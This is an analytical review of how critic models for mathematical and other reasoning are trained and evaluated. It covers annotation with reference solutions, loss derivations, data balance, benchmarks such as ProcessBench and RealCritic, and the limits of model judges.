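Liu and colleagues tested their filter on MathVista with Qwen2-VL-7B as the actor. Accuracy was 58.9 per cent with an untrained critic, 63.3 after training on unfiltered critiques and 64.8 after training on filtered ones. Most of the gain came from training on critiques, even unfiltered ones, and the filter added 1.5 percentage points. If they used MathVista's standard public test set of 1,000 questions, the difference is 15 questions, which could be partly luck. The filtered dataset was also smaller, so the filter may have improved the quality of the data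 more than the result suggests.

Tang and colleagues controlled for training set size by using 10,000 examples both with and without the self-check. Without it, the critic scored 0.8 points lower on correcting solutions (56.0 against 56.8) and 3.0 points lower on locating errors (37.2 against 40.2). We would expect the larger drop in locating errors if the self-check removes critiques that reject only the final answer, since a critic trained on these would often identify a wrong solution but name the wrong step.

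## Fine-tuning a critic that will not see the correct solution

Each critique that survives filtering becomes the target of a training example. For trace B in the jacket problem, an example might look like this:

- Input: the problem, trace B and an instruction to find the first error.
- Target: "Step 3 adds back 16 dollars as if that were the discount. The shop took 20 per cent off the original price, but step 2 takes 20 per cent of the sale price."

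Trace A, which the annotator used as its reference, appears in neither part.

### The loss and the input

Let q be the problem, s the faulty trace and c₁ to c_T the word-pieces of the target critique. Fine-tuning reduces the cross-entropy loss

L = −Σₜ log P(cₜ | q, s, c₁ … cₜ₋₁)

Here P is the probability the critic assigns to the next word-piece, given the input and the critique so far. A word-piece with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Zhang and colleagues mask the input, so its word-pieces add nothing to the loss. Without the mask, the critic would also learn to write solutions like trace B.

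The fine-tuning loss weights every token of the critique equally. The "3" in "Step 3" determines whether the critique points to the right place, but it is one of about forty tokens, and a wrong step number adds no more to the loss than an unexpected synonym. A critic can therefore reduce its loss a good deal by learning the style of the critiques, without getting much better at finding errors.

| Pipeline | Input | Target |
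|---|---|---|
| SCORE | Question and wrong solution | Feedback on the first faulty step, then a corrected solution |
| SCRIT | Problem and a right or wrong solution | Comments on the steps, a verdict, the number of the first wrong step, then a corrected solution |
| MMC | Image, question and a right or wrong solution | A critique or "No corrections needed.", plus a score |
| AlignRAG | Question, documents and weak response | A critique, then the better response |

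Tang and colleagues also leave out the notes that SCRIT's annotator made on the reference solution. The corrected solution stays in the target but comes after the critique, so the critic can't use it to find the error.

The wording of a critique can still show that the annotator saw something the critic will not see. If SCORE's annotator wrote "unlike Answer 2", the critic would learn to cite a solution that isn't in its input. MMC's prompt forbids any mention of the standard answer or the comparison. This removes such phrases, but the critique may still depend on information that only the annotator had.

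### What the critic has to guess

A short derivation shows what happens to that information. Take one faulty trace s for problem q. Let R(r) be the probability that the pipeline picks the correct solution r as the reference, and A(c | q, s, r) the probability that the annotator then writes critique c. Across many training examples, the critic meets critique c with probability

Ā(c | q, s) = Σᵣ R(r) × A(c | q, s, r)

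The average loss per critique is

−Σ_c Ā(c | q, s) × log P(c | q, s)

By Gibbs' inequality, this is lowest when P equals Ā. The critic therefore does best by reproducing the annotator's distribution of critiques, averaged over all the references the annotator might have seen. If the pipeline filters critiques, the average covers only those that pass.

The averaging is often harmless. An annotator might explain trace B's mistake with an equation when trace A is the reference, and with fifths when trace C is the reference. The critic would learn to use each explanation some of the time, and both would be accurate.

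A problem arises when the correct critique depends on something the critic can't work out. Suppose step 4 of a long solution gives the value of an integral as 12 and step 7 gives it as 15. The critic can detect the conflict but can't evaluate the integral. The annotator didn't need to evaluate it, because the reference solution contained the value. If the annotator marked step 4 as wrong in half of such cases and step 7 in the other half, the critic with the lowest loss gives each step number a probability of 0.5.

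Even when steps 4 and 7 are equally likely to be wrong, the critic won't say so. SCORE's format allows two verdicts on a step, correct or incorrect, and SCRIT's takes a single step number. The training data therefore contains "Step 4 is incorrect" and "Step 7 is incorrect", but nothing like "one of these must be wrong". The critic names one of the two steps with full confidence and is wrong half the time. In training, a true reason usually followed "Step 4 is incorrect because", so the critic writes something that sounds like one, even if step 4 is correct. Critique 2, with its invented arithmetic slip, could easily come about this way.

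More examples of the same kind wouldn't help, because a critic that can't evaluate the integral can't do better than 0.5. If the odds were 60 to 40, a critic that always chose the more likely step would be wrong 40 per cent of the time, and one that sampled from its probabilities would be wrong 48 per cent.

Liu and colleagues show a failure that fits this pattern. A solution that counts the cells on a grid's diagonals includes twice the cell where they cross, and MMC's critic misses the mistake. Liu and colleagues attribute such failures to the critic's limited reasoning ability. An annotator given the correct count would at least have known that the total was too high.

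The doubt is still present in the critic's probabilities, so several sampled critiques of the same trace would disagree about the step. Researchers could also put doubt into the training data by finding such disagreements and rewriting the target as "steps 4 and 7 conflict, so recalculate the integral", which would be true every time. The descriptions of the four pipelines don't mention this.

The derivation also shows where a critic's new knowledge comes from. Suppose the annotator, a model M, obeys Bayes' theorem, as Zhang and colleagues assume in their argument for using a reference. Suppose also that the pipeline drew its references from everything M might write as a revision, right or wrong. Averaging over them would give back M(c | q, s), the critiques that M already writes without a reference, and the critic would learn nothing. When only correct revisions can serve as references,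 the average becomes

M(c | q, s) × M(correct revision | q, s, c) / M(correct revision | q, s)

Critiques that often lead to a correct revision gain probability, and the others lose it. In this idealised case, all the new information comes from knowing which solutions are correct. Writing many direct critiques, and keeping each with a probability equal to its rate of correct revisions, would give the same result without a reference. This would be slow, because with the invented probabilities used earlier for trace B, only about one direct critique in ten would be kept. Real models are not this consistent, so a written comparison may help them more than the formula suggests.

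### Did AlignRAG's critic see the better response?

The AlignRAG paper is inconsistent about the input its critic receives during training. The printed loss is the probability of the critique given the question, the documents, the weak response and the better response, and the fine-tuning pseudo-code uses the same four inputs. At test time, the pseudo-code gives the critic only the question, the documents and the current response. A critic trained as the formula describes could learn to find errors by comparing the two responses, which it could not do at test time without the better response.

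The prompt templates at the end of the paper suggest that Wei and colleagues trained the critic without the better response in its input. In the fine-tuning template, the input contains the question, the documents and the weak response, and the better response appears only in the output, after the critique. The test-time template has the same input and instruction. The formula is therefore most likely a slip.

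The templates have errors of their own, though. The template for the actor's first response at test time has a slot for the right answer. Wei and colleagues almost certainly left it empty, since actors given the right answer would have scored higher than the 57 to 59 per cent they achieved without a critic.

### How much of the solution to criticise

Zhang and colleagues cut each critique off after the first faulty step because, they argue, a model without a reference solution can hardly find and fix every error in one pass. They tested this on GSM8K with LLaMA-2-13B, and also tried separate models for critique and revision. The table shows accuracy with an oracle verifier, which always correctly identifies the solutions that need revising.

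| Critique covers | One model writes critique and revision | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| First faulty step only | 49.5 | 43.6 |
| Every step | 46.4 | 47.0 |

Ending the critique at the first error helps by 3.1 points when one model writes the critique and revises the answer, but hurts by 3.4 points when separate models do. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this difference. Perhaps a model that has just written the critique can continue from it, while a separate reviser also needs the later mistakes pointed out. MMC and AlignRAG use a separate critic and actor, so SCORE's result doesn't support leaving out later errors there. The choice also mattered much less when the verifier made mistakes, with all four versions scoring between 39.4 and 40.2.

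### Correct solutions and the balance of the data

SCRIT and MMC both train on correct solutions as well as faulty ones, but with different targets. In MMC, the target for every correct solution is the sentence "No corrections needed," so the critic has to decide whether a solution is correct before writing any analysis. SCRIT's critic comments on the steps before giving its verdict, so the verdict can draw on the comments.

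Tang and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions while keeping the total at 10,000 examples.

| Share of correct solutions | Score for correcting solutions | Score for locating errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 56.6 | 41.0 |
| 50 per cent | 56.8 | 40.2 |
| 75 per cent | 55.1 | 38.1 |

They conclude that the critic learns more from faulty solutions, because it has to look for the error instead of confirming that each step is right. Some of these differences may be noise. When they took all the solutions from a single model, trying each of the seven in turn, the scores ranged from 55.9 to 56.5 for correction and from 39.2 to 40.9 for locating errors. The gap between the scores at 25 and 50 per cent is no larger than these ranges, but the drop at 75 per cent is more convincing.

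Averaging could also explain the drop. If the critic can't tell whether a trace is sound, it learns to approve it as often as similar traces were correct in training. With 75 per cent of the training solutions correct, a critic that always chose the likelier verdict would approve every trace it couldn't judge.

The best balance should also depend on how often the actor is right. Suppose a feature is three times as common in faulty solutions as in correct ones. After balanced training, a critic would put the chance of an error in a solution with that feature at 75 per cent. If the actor is right nine times out of ten, the true chance is only 25 per cent, so the critic will object to many correct solutions.

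### A separate score for correctness

MMC's critic has a second way to express its verdict. Liu and colleagues add a small network, the *score head*, which outputs a number v̂ between 0 and 1 for how likely the solution is to be correct. Its loss is

L_score = −[v log v̂ + (1 − v) log(1 − v̂)]

where v is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. Training minimises L + λL_score, with λ setting the weight of the score. Unlike the critique, the score can express doubt, because 0.5 is a perfectly good output.

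Adding the score head raised accuracy on MathVista from 64.8 to 68.1 per cent, more than twice the gain from filtering. Liu and colleagues say the head improves both the critiques and the judgement of answers. But the score also decides when the actor should stop revising, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of better critiques from the effect of this stopping rule. Training with the head but ignoring its score at test time could have separated them.

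Results from SCORE suggest that knowing when to revise matters a great deal. The same trained model raised Gemma-7B's accuracy on GSM8K by 0.4 points when a small trained verifier chose the solutions to revise, by 6.2 points when GPT-4 chose them and by 11.1 points when an oracle did. MMC's score is much less accurate than an oracle. In the first round, the actor's accuracy was 58.2 per cent and MMC sent 335 solutions back for revision. If the test had 1,000 questions, 418 answers were wrong, so at least 83 wrong answers passed as correct.

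### Supervised or preference training

Cross-entropy training shows the critic only good critiques. Preference training shows it a better critique c⁺ and a worse one c⁻ of the same response. Wei and colleagues print the loss as

−log σ(β log [P(c⁺) / P(c⁻)])

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how strongly the ratio counts. The loss falls as the better critique becomes more probable relative to the worse one. The table shows accuracy, averaged over seven datasets, when actors used each kind of critic.

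| Actor | Untrained critic | Preference training | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.3 | 48.9 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 49.5 | 51.0 | 53.6 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 45.2 | 47.1 | 51.1 |

The template for the preference data labels the weak critique "Chosen" and the gold critique "Rejected", but in the loss, the pseudo-code and the text, the stronger model's critique is the preferred one. If Wei and colleagues had trained on the reversed labels, the comparison would be invalid. The results suggest that they didn't, because the preference-trained critic beat the untrained one by 1.5 to 1.9 points, and a critic trained to prefer bad critiques would probably have done worse.

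The comparison still does not isolate the effect of the loss, because the two critics also learn from different data. According to the pseudo-code, a weak model and a strong model write the preference critiques without a better response to compare against. The supervised critic learns from contrastive critiques, and its targets also include the better response. In the earlier comparison, where the supervised critic learned from direct critiques, actors scored 49.6, 51.4 and 47.6, in the order of the table, all within 0.7 points of the scores for preference training. Most of the advantage of supervised training therefore seems to come from the data rather than the loss.

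### Training on critiques to become a better solver

Wei and colleagues call their supervised stage "Critique Fine-Tuning", a name they take from a method with a different purpose. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) trains models on critiques to make them better at solving problems. The input is a question with an answer that may be wrong, and the target is a critique by GPT-4o that ends by judging the answer right or wrong. At test time the model answers the question without writing a critique.

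They made 50,000 such examples, mostly in mathematics, from questions collected on educational websites. They then compared this training with ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to write answers. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. For ordinary fine-tuning, it gives the result for the best of three sets of answers.

| Model | Before training | Trained on answers | Trained on critiques |
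|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 38.2 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

Critiques are usually longer than answers, but length doesn't explain the gain. With critiques about as long as the answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still averaged 55.2.

GPT-4o wrote its critiques without seeing a reference solution, so the student model doesn't have to guess at one. But the student is also trained on GPT-4o's mistakes. Wang and colleagues read 50 of the critiques and found inaccuracies in about 20 per cent. In one, GPT-4o repeated the solution's faulty simplification and approved the wrong roots of a quadratic equation.

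The trained models are not reliable critics either. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B checked its own answers and tried again after finding fault, it scored at best 77.9 per cent on the MATH benchmark, compared with 78.8 for answering directly at the same temperature. On a question about how many ways there are to pair four bowls with four glasses, the model approved an answer of 1 in one attempt and rejected the correct answer, 16, in another.

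The gain in problem-solving may depend little on the content of the critiques. Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 600 critiques of solutions to a single problem, about the pressure of wind on a sail. Its average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.3 to 42.2 per cent, though in a more careful evaluation the untrained model scored 32.2. Training on 600 correct solutions to the same problem lowered the average to 22.9. One problem can't teach much new mathematics, so the critiques probably brought out abilities the model already had. Better solving after this kind of training is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to write accurate critiques.

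In *Double-Checker*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) train one model both to solve problems and to criticise and revise its own solutions. Their annotator knows whether the answer is right but doesn't see a reference solution. The training input doesn't include the verdict, so the model has to infer whether the answer is right. They used 1,730 examples, including some of plain problem-solving. The 7-billion-parameter model's average over five benchmarks rose from 51.1 to 61.9 per cent, compared with 53.9 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions.

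Much of the increase comes from GPQA, where the model went from 20.7 to 44.4 per cent. The starting score is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, so the model may have been losing marks for something other than its reasoning. On the other four benchmarks, the average rose from 58.7 to 66.3, compared with 61.4 after ordinary fine-tuning. The model trained on critiques also had up to three rounds to revise its answer. Xu and colleagues don't report how often its critiques were accurate.

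## Measuring whether critiques are specific and accurate

Researchers have to test critiques directly, because a model can have a low training loss or get better at solving problems without writing good critiques. A critique is *accurate* if everything it states about the trace is true. It is *specific* to the extent that it would not fit a different faulty solution. In the jacket problem, critique 1 is accurate but hardly specific, and critique 2 is specific but false.

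Researchers usually measure something narrower than specificity or accuracy, such as whether a critique gives the right verdict on the solution, points to the right location, explains the error correctly, covers all the errors (completeness) or helps an actor revise. The table shows how the critiques of trace B do on these five tests.

| Critique | Verdict | Location | Explanation | Complete | Useful for revision |
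|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: vague | Right | None | Too vague to test | No | Hardly |
| 2: invented slip | Right | One step early | Wrong | No | No, it leads to 98 |
| 3: gives the answer | Right | Final answer only | None | No | Yes, by copying |
| 4: explains the error | Right | Right | Right | Yes | Yes |

All four critiques get the verdict right, so a test of verdicts alone would not distinguish them. Critique 3 does well on usefulness even though it gives no explanation.

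Trace B has only one error, so a critique that mentions it is complete. Suppose the question also asked for the price of two jackets and the trace continued "2 × 96 = 182". Critique 4 would still be accurate but would mention only one of the two errors. Its *precision*, the share of its claims that are true, would be 1, and its *recall*, the share of the errors that it mentions, would be 1/2. Adding critique 2 to it would lower the precision to 1/2 and leave the recall unchanged. OpenAI's CriticGPT reported non-existent bugs, which lowered its precision, and contractors working with it raised that precision with little loss of recall.

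### Finding the first error

The most common test of whether a critic can locate an error is *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2024), which contains 3,400 solutions by 12 open models to problems ranging from school to olympiad level. People with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first faulty step in each solution, or marked the solution as sound. They looked only for the first error because later steps are hard to label. If a solution wrongly computes x = 2 and then uses that value correctly, people can reasonably disagree about whether the later steps are wrong.

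A model taking the test has to name the same step. Let a be the percentage of faulty solutions for which it does so, and b the percentage of sound solutions that it accepts. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

F1 is the harmonic mean of a critic's accuracy on incorrect solutions (a) and its accuracy on correct ones (b). If one rate is 90 per cent and the other is 30, F1 is 2 × 90 × 30 / 120 = 45, although the ordinary average is 60. A critic that accepts everything gets zero because a is zero. But a lenient critic with a = 30 and b = 90 has the same F1 as a suspicious one with a = 90 and b = 30, and these would cause quite different problems in use, so the two rates are worth reporting separately.

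Human annotators hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions, much as the pipelines do for their annotator models. Three people marked each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. If no three agreed, the team discarded the solution, which happened about 30 per cent of the time. Among the solutions kept from the hardest set, Omni-MATH, the first three annotators all agreed on 80.1 per cent of the correct ones, but they all chose the same step in only 47.8 per cent of the faulty ones. The discarded solutions probably include many of the hardest to judge, so scores on ProcessBench may overstate how well a critic would do on solutions in general.

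The labels also show how often solutions reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, as trace D does. Annotators found a faulty step in 3.5 per cent of solutions with right answers on GSM8K, 18.8 per cent on MATH, 32.2 per cent on OlympiadBench and 51.8 per cent on Omni-MATH. If an annotator model uses olympiad solutions with right answers as references, those references will therefore often be flawed.

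ProcessBench is still in use, but it doesn't test explanations. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) applies it to a scoring model that writes no critiques, and takes the first step with a score below 0.5 as the predicted error. A critic that answered "step 3" for trace B would get full credit if the annotators had also chosen step 3, even if its explanation were nonsense. If they had chosen step 2, where the reasoning first uses the wrong base, it would get no credit, however good its explanation.

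### Judging a critique by its correction

Having the critic correct the solution tests more than whether it can locate the error. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), from the team behind SCRIT, gives a model a problem and a solution, has it write a critique followed by a corrected solution, and checks the corrected solution's final answer. The benchmark has 2,093 solutions from eight datasets, five in mathematics and three with multiple-choice questions, mostly on science. About half the solutions have the right answer.

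The study responded to an earlier benchmark, CriticBench, which treats a critique as good if its verdict is right. To see how often that criterion fails, the study had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critique solutions to problems from the MATH dataset, and graduate students in science and engineering read the critiques.

| Students' judgement | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 55.3 per cent | 14.6 per cent |
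| Low quality | 26.0 per cent | 4.1 per cent |

The critic's verdict was right in 81.3 per cent of cases, but about a third of the critiques with right verdicts were poor. Either the critic rejected a wrong solution without finding its real error, or it accepted a correct solution while objecting to one of its steps. Critique 2 is an example of the first kind.

The 14.6 per cent in the right-hand column is an artefact of how quality was defined. When the verdict was wrong, the students counted a critique as low quality only if its analysis contradicted the verdict. A critique that approved every step of a wrong solution therefore counted as high quality. A better figure is 55.3 per cent, the share of critiques with both a right verdict and an acceptable analysis. The sample was also small. The paper mentions 100 problems, and the percentages would fit a total of about 123 critiques.

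Critique 2 would normally fail in RealCritic because a correction that followed it would give 98. A critic that rejects trace D's reasoning and reaches 100 properly gets full credit there, whereas a test of verdicts based on final answers would penalise it. But a critic that simply approves trace D, despite its flawed reasoning, also gets full credit. Tang and colleagues made such cases more likely by taking solutions with correct answers from weaker models where they could. In one, a model with half a billion parameters gives a garbled explanation but the right number of decimal digits in 1/2¹⁰.

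On the balanced set, a critic that leaves every solution unchanged scores about 50 per cent, as does one that fixes half of the wrong solutions and spoils half of the right ones. This makes about 50 per cent the baseline for judging a critic's score. GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 30.5 per cent on the difficult science questions of GPQA, which means it spoiled more solutions than it fixed and would have scored higher by approving all of them.

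A larger problem is that a model can write a poor critique, ignore it and solve the problem from scratch. The critic is instructed to keep the original steps up to the error, and the team wrote a prompt for a second model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to catch violations. The team made this check optional because 98 of the 100 critiques that people checked followed the required format. But a critique can come before the correction and still contribute nothing to it, so RealCritic measures a mixture of criticising and solving.

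### The two measures used for SCRIT

The results for SCRIT use two scores, one for correcting solutions and one for locating errors. The correction score comes from RealCritic and averages results on three sets of solutions: one with only wrong answers, one balanced between right and wrong, and one written by the untrained model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. A critic that approved everything would score zero on the first set, about 50 on the second and roughly 64 on the third, for an average of about 38. The 64 is that model's accuracy when it answered these questions directly. As a critic, it scored 53.0, so solutions that were already correct account for much of its score.

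The second score adapts ProcessBench and a similar set of human labels called PRM800K. Tang and colleagues changed the rules so that the critic's correction must also be right, but the step it names may be one step away from the one humans labeled.

They added the first rule because of cases like the handshake problem, where a critic chose the right step without understanding the mistake. In another case, a critic agreed with the annotators that step 3 of a solution was wrong, but misunderstood how to sum a finite geometric series and reached another wrong answer, 2047/2048. They added the second rule because consecutive steps often share an error. In a problem about remainders, one step identifies a repeating pattern incorrectly and the next applies it, so people could reasonably blame either step. For trace B, the rule would accept either step 2 or step 3.

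On short solutions, this tolerance makes guessing much easier. The faulty GSM8K solutions in ProcessBench have 5.3 steps on average. If a solution has five steps and the error is equally likely to be in any of them, a random guess is exactly right 20 per cent of the time and within one step 52 per cent of the time. With nine steps, which is closer to the length of the olympiad solutions, the figures are 11 and 31 per cent.

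Requiring a correct fix has a much larger effect in the opposite direction. Both teams tested OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, and the table compares its F1 scores.

| Problems | Exact step, no correction needed | Step within one, with a right correction |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.2 | 88.0 |
| MATH | 88.9 | 81.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 87.2 | 53.0 |
| Omni-MATH | 82.4 | 38.6 |

The teams used different prompts, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. Still, o1-mini lost more than half of its score on Omni-MATH under a rule that was more lenient about the step. When a critic finds the step but fails to correct it, its explanation of the error may be wrong, as with the geometric series, or the explanation may be right and the problem too hard for the critic to finish. Researchers would have to read the critiques to find out which was more common. On olympiad problems, a low score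 under SCRIT's rules is therefore weak evidence of bad critiques, but a high score is fairly good evidence of sound ones.

### Does the content of a critique matter?

Measuring critique quality carefully matters mainly if models learn less from vague or irrelevant critiques. Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, using a model that reads critiques during training but never writes them. The training input is a problem, the model's own first answer and a critique by a stronger model. The target is the stronger model's improved answer. At test time, the trained model sees only the problem.

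They made three versions of a dataset of about 10,000 problems. The first answers and the targets were identical in all three, and only the critiques differed:

- Relevant critiques, which identified the error in that particular answer.
- Irrelevant critiques, which came from other problems.
- One generic critique for every problem: "The answer is incorrect. Please review and provide a corrected solution."

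The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| Critiques in training | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME24 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 55.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 | 85.5 |
| Irrelevant | 53.3 | 18.3 | 6.7 | 85.6 |
| Generic | 54.0 | 26.7 | 7.8 | 85.7 |

On the three harder tests, relevant critiques did best and irrelevant ones worst. An irrelevant critique is detailed and well written but false of the answer it accompanies, so critiques that were specific but inaccurate did worse than ones that weren't specific. This suggests that a critic should be vague when it would otherwise have to invent a detail. Critique 2 might be even more harmful than an irrelevant critique, because it sounds as though it concerns trace B, while a model could learn to ignore a critique about a different problem.

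The versions do not differ on GSM8K. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling, since the model already scored 85.3 per cent before training. About one problem in seven remained unsolved, so the ceiling is specific to this model and this kind of training.

Some of the gaps are small. Relevant critiques beat the generic one by two of the 40 problems on AMC23 and by between one and two of the 30 on AIME24. The drop of about five problems from irrelevant critiques on AMC23 is more convincing. Relevant critiques could also contain the answer, so they differed from the generic one in more than specificity. In a published example about the mass of a nitride anion, the critique explains that each ion has 10 electrons instead of 7 and then works out the correct mass. The experiment can't separate the effect of that explanation from the effect of the worked answer.

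### Damaging one property at a time

*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the properties, though it is about video descriptions rather than mathematics. A model drafted a detailed description of a short video, a trained person wrote a critique of the draft, and the model used the critique to revise it. The person had to keep improving the critique until the revised description was right. This works like a strict revision filter with a human in charge.

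The team then had Gemini-2.5-Pro damage the finished critiques in one of three ways. It could make a critique inaccurate, changing "the man is wearing black, not white" to "the man is wearing blue, not white"; remove the fix, leaving "the man is not wearing white"; or make the critique incomplete by deleting one of the necessary corrections. The team trained models on each version and tested them on describing videos, choosing the better of two descriptions, and writing critiques.

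| Critiques in training | Describing | Choosing | Critiquing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, with a second check | 18.2 | 89.8 | 41.7 |
| Human, before the second check | 14.8 | 73.1 | 35.7 |
| Fix removed | 13.4 | 67.2 | 32.9 |
| Incomplete | 12.5 | 56.6 | 28.7 |
| Inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1 | 21.9 |
| Written by Gemini-2.5-Pro without seeing the video | 10.9 | 44.5 | 21.1 |

Inaccuracy did the most harm on all three tasks. Models trained on inaccurate critiques did only slightly better than models trained on critiques that Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote by guessing what was in the video. The second check also made a large difference, so even ordinary mistakes by trained people seem to matter.

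All three kinds of damage did harm, but their ranking is less certain. Changing one point and deleting one point don't damage a critique equally, and a wrong point also leaves the original error uncorrected, which makes the critique incomplete as well. The scores for describing and critiquing use BLEU-4, which counts short word sequences shared with a human-written text. Writing "blue" instead of "black" barely lowers that score, so a critic could score well while getting the crucial word wrong. The scores for choosing don't depend on wording, and they put the three versions in the same order. But the inaccurate version scored only 47.1 per cent, below the 50 expected from guessing, which is a surprisingly large effect for a change to the critiques. The damaged critiques may also have led to worse revised descriptions in the training data.

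The benefit of including a fix doesn't carry over directly to mathematics. In a video description, the fix is the missing fact, but in the jacket problem the most direct fix is "the original price was 100 dollars", which is answer leakage.

### Reading the critiques

Automatic scores don't show what is wrong with bad critiques. Padmakumar, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Setting The Table with Intent*, had GPT-4o propose columns for tables that compare research papers, then critique and revise its own proposals. Revision made the columns match human-made ones slightly less well. Revision helped when GPT-4o could see the human-made columns while writing the critique. To find out why the critiques it wrote without seeing them failed, one of the researchers read 25 of these critiques. Six were too generic, five contained faulty reasoning and five contained small factual errors.

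One of the factual errors concerned a proposed table about energy management in buildings. The critique asked for a new column on the limitations of smart sensors, but an existing column's definition already covered them. The request sounds specific and sensible, and only someone who reads the definitions would notice the mistake. One reader judged just 25 critiques, so the exact shares mean little, and errors may take other forms in mathematics. Still, filtering out the vague critiques would have left the false ones in place.

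*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains 951 critiques of arguments on subjects that have no answer key, such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales, including correctness (whether its claims are true), clarity, strength (how well it succeeds against the point it attacks), centrality (how much that point matters to the argument) and dead weight (how much of the critique is beside the point). Rating a short argument and critique took 5 to 15 minutes.

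One example works much like the jacket problem. The argument claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

According to one critique, premise 1 already contains an "ought", but the premise only reports what someone believes. According to another, premise 2 is partly a moral claim, because anyone who accepts that all of that person's beliefs are true also accepts her moral beliefs. Both critiques are short and clear, and both reject the argument, but only the second correctly identifies the fault.

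| Critique attacks | Clarity | Correctness | Strength | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | 1.00 | 0–0.20 | 0–0.10 | 0–0.05 |
| Premise 2 | 0.90–1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95–1.00 |

The three experts agreed closely here, which is encouraging because the subject has no answer key. But they could disagree about whether a weakness in a critique should lower its strength or its centrality, so Cooper and colleagues recommend using only the product of the two. One person supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings, so the dataset partly reflects that person's judgement.

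### What a model judge can miss

Having experts read critiques is slow, so researchers often have a language model rate them instead. When Claude Opus 4 rated the mistaken critique of premise 1, it gave 1.0 for correctness and 0.9 overall. It wrote that the premise describes a belief, but still accepted the objection and praised its precision. This was among the model's largest errors on the dataset, but Cooper and colleagues consider it a typical kind of error, in which the model reaches a conclusion without thinking very hard. Worked examples in the prompt prevented some of these failures, while the models' built-in reasoning modes made little difference.

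The researchers also compared how judges and experts ranked critiques of the same argument, giving more weight to mistakes where the experts saw a large difference. GPT-5 did best, with an error of 0.080, against 0.173 for random ratings, though later models may well do better. These results may overstate the judges' ability. The long critiques that the researchers wrote are almost always strong and the model-written ones are more often weak, so a judge could do fairly well by recognising the style.

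Kapusuzoglu and colleagues used a model judge to rate 20,000 of their training critiques from 1 to 5 on specificity and informativeness. Specificity measured whether a critique referred to particular steps or quantities, and informativeness measured whether it identified the error and suggested a fix. The researchers tested the judge on 600 critiques, a third of them real.

| Type of critique | Informativeness | Specificity |
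|---|---|---|
| Real | 4.26 | 4.39 |
| Platitudes such as "Try again" | 1.74 | 1.04 |
| About a different problem | 1.00 | 1.18 |

The judge did not approve every critique. But critiques of a different problem are full of particular steps and quantities, so they should have scored well on specificity as defined. The judge seems to have marked them down for being irrelevant, so its two scores may not measure separate things.

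The test was also too easy, because platitudes and critiques of the wrong problem are obvious. Critique 2 is harder to reject because it names a real step of trace B and quotes a real calculation from it. The judge has to work out 20 per cent of 80 to see that the critique invented the error. With harder mathematics, the judge may make the same mistake as the critic, particularly if both come from the same model.

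A harder test could borrow the video study's method by changing one detail in a critique that people have confirmed and checking whether the judge's rating falls. For example, swapping "original price" and "sale price" in critique 4 would leave it just as fluent and specific, but the critique would then tell the actor the opposite of what went wrong.

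## Do critics trained by comparison perform better?

Critics usually score higher after training on contrastive critiques, but training on any kind of critique might have the same effect. A fairer test of comparison keeps the problems and faulty solutions fixed and changes only how the annotator writes the critiques. Tang and colleagues ran such a test for SCRIT, and Wei and colleagues ran a similar one for AlignRAG.

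### Contrastive, direct and injected-error critiques

For SCRIT, Tang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write contrastive critiques, direct critiques, and critiques of solutions to which it had added a mistake. They then trained a separate copy of the model on each set.

| Training data | Score for correcting solutions | Score for locating errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 37.8 |
| Direct critiques, where scores level off | 55.1 | 38.7 |
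| Injected errors, with the most data | 49.0 | Unstable |
| 10,000 contrastive critiques | 56.8 | 40.2 |
| 170,000 contrastive critiques | 58.3 | 45.1 |

Training on direct critiques raised the location score by only 0.9 points, compared with 7.3 for contrastive ones. Rubber-stamping would produce this result, because a model trained on its own approvals of wrong solutions learns to approve more of them. More direct critiques probably wouldn't have closed the gap, because the scores had stopped rising. The differences are also too large to be noise like that seen earlier, when changing the model that wrote the solutions moved the scores by less than two points.

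The critic trained on injected errors was worse at correcting solutions than the untrained model. Tang and colleagues found that the model inserting the errors mostly made simple, repetitive mistakes, such as arithmetic slips and mixed-up variables. Practicing on these does little to help a critic with trace B in the jacket problem, where the arithmetic is right. The result is evidence against letting a model choose the errors, but not necessarily against inserting errors people designed, as the contractors did for CriticGPT.

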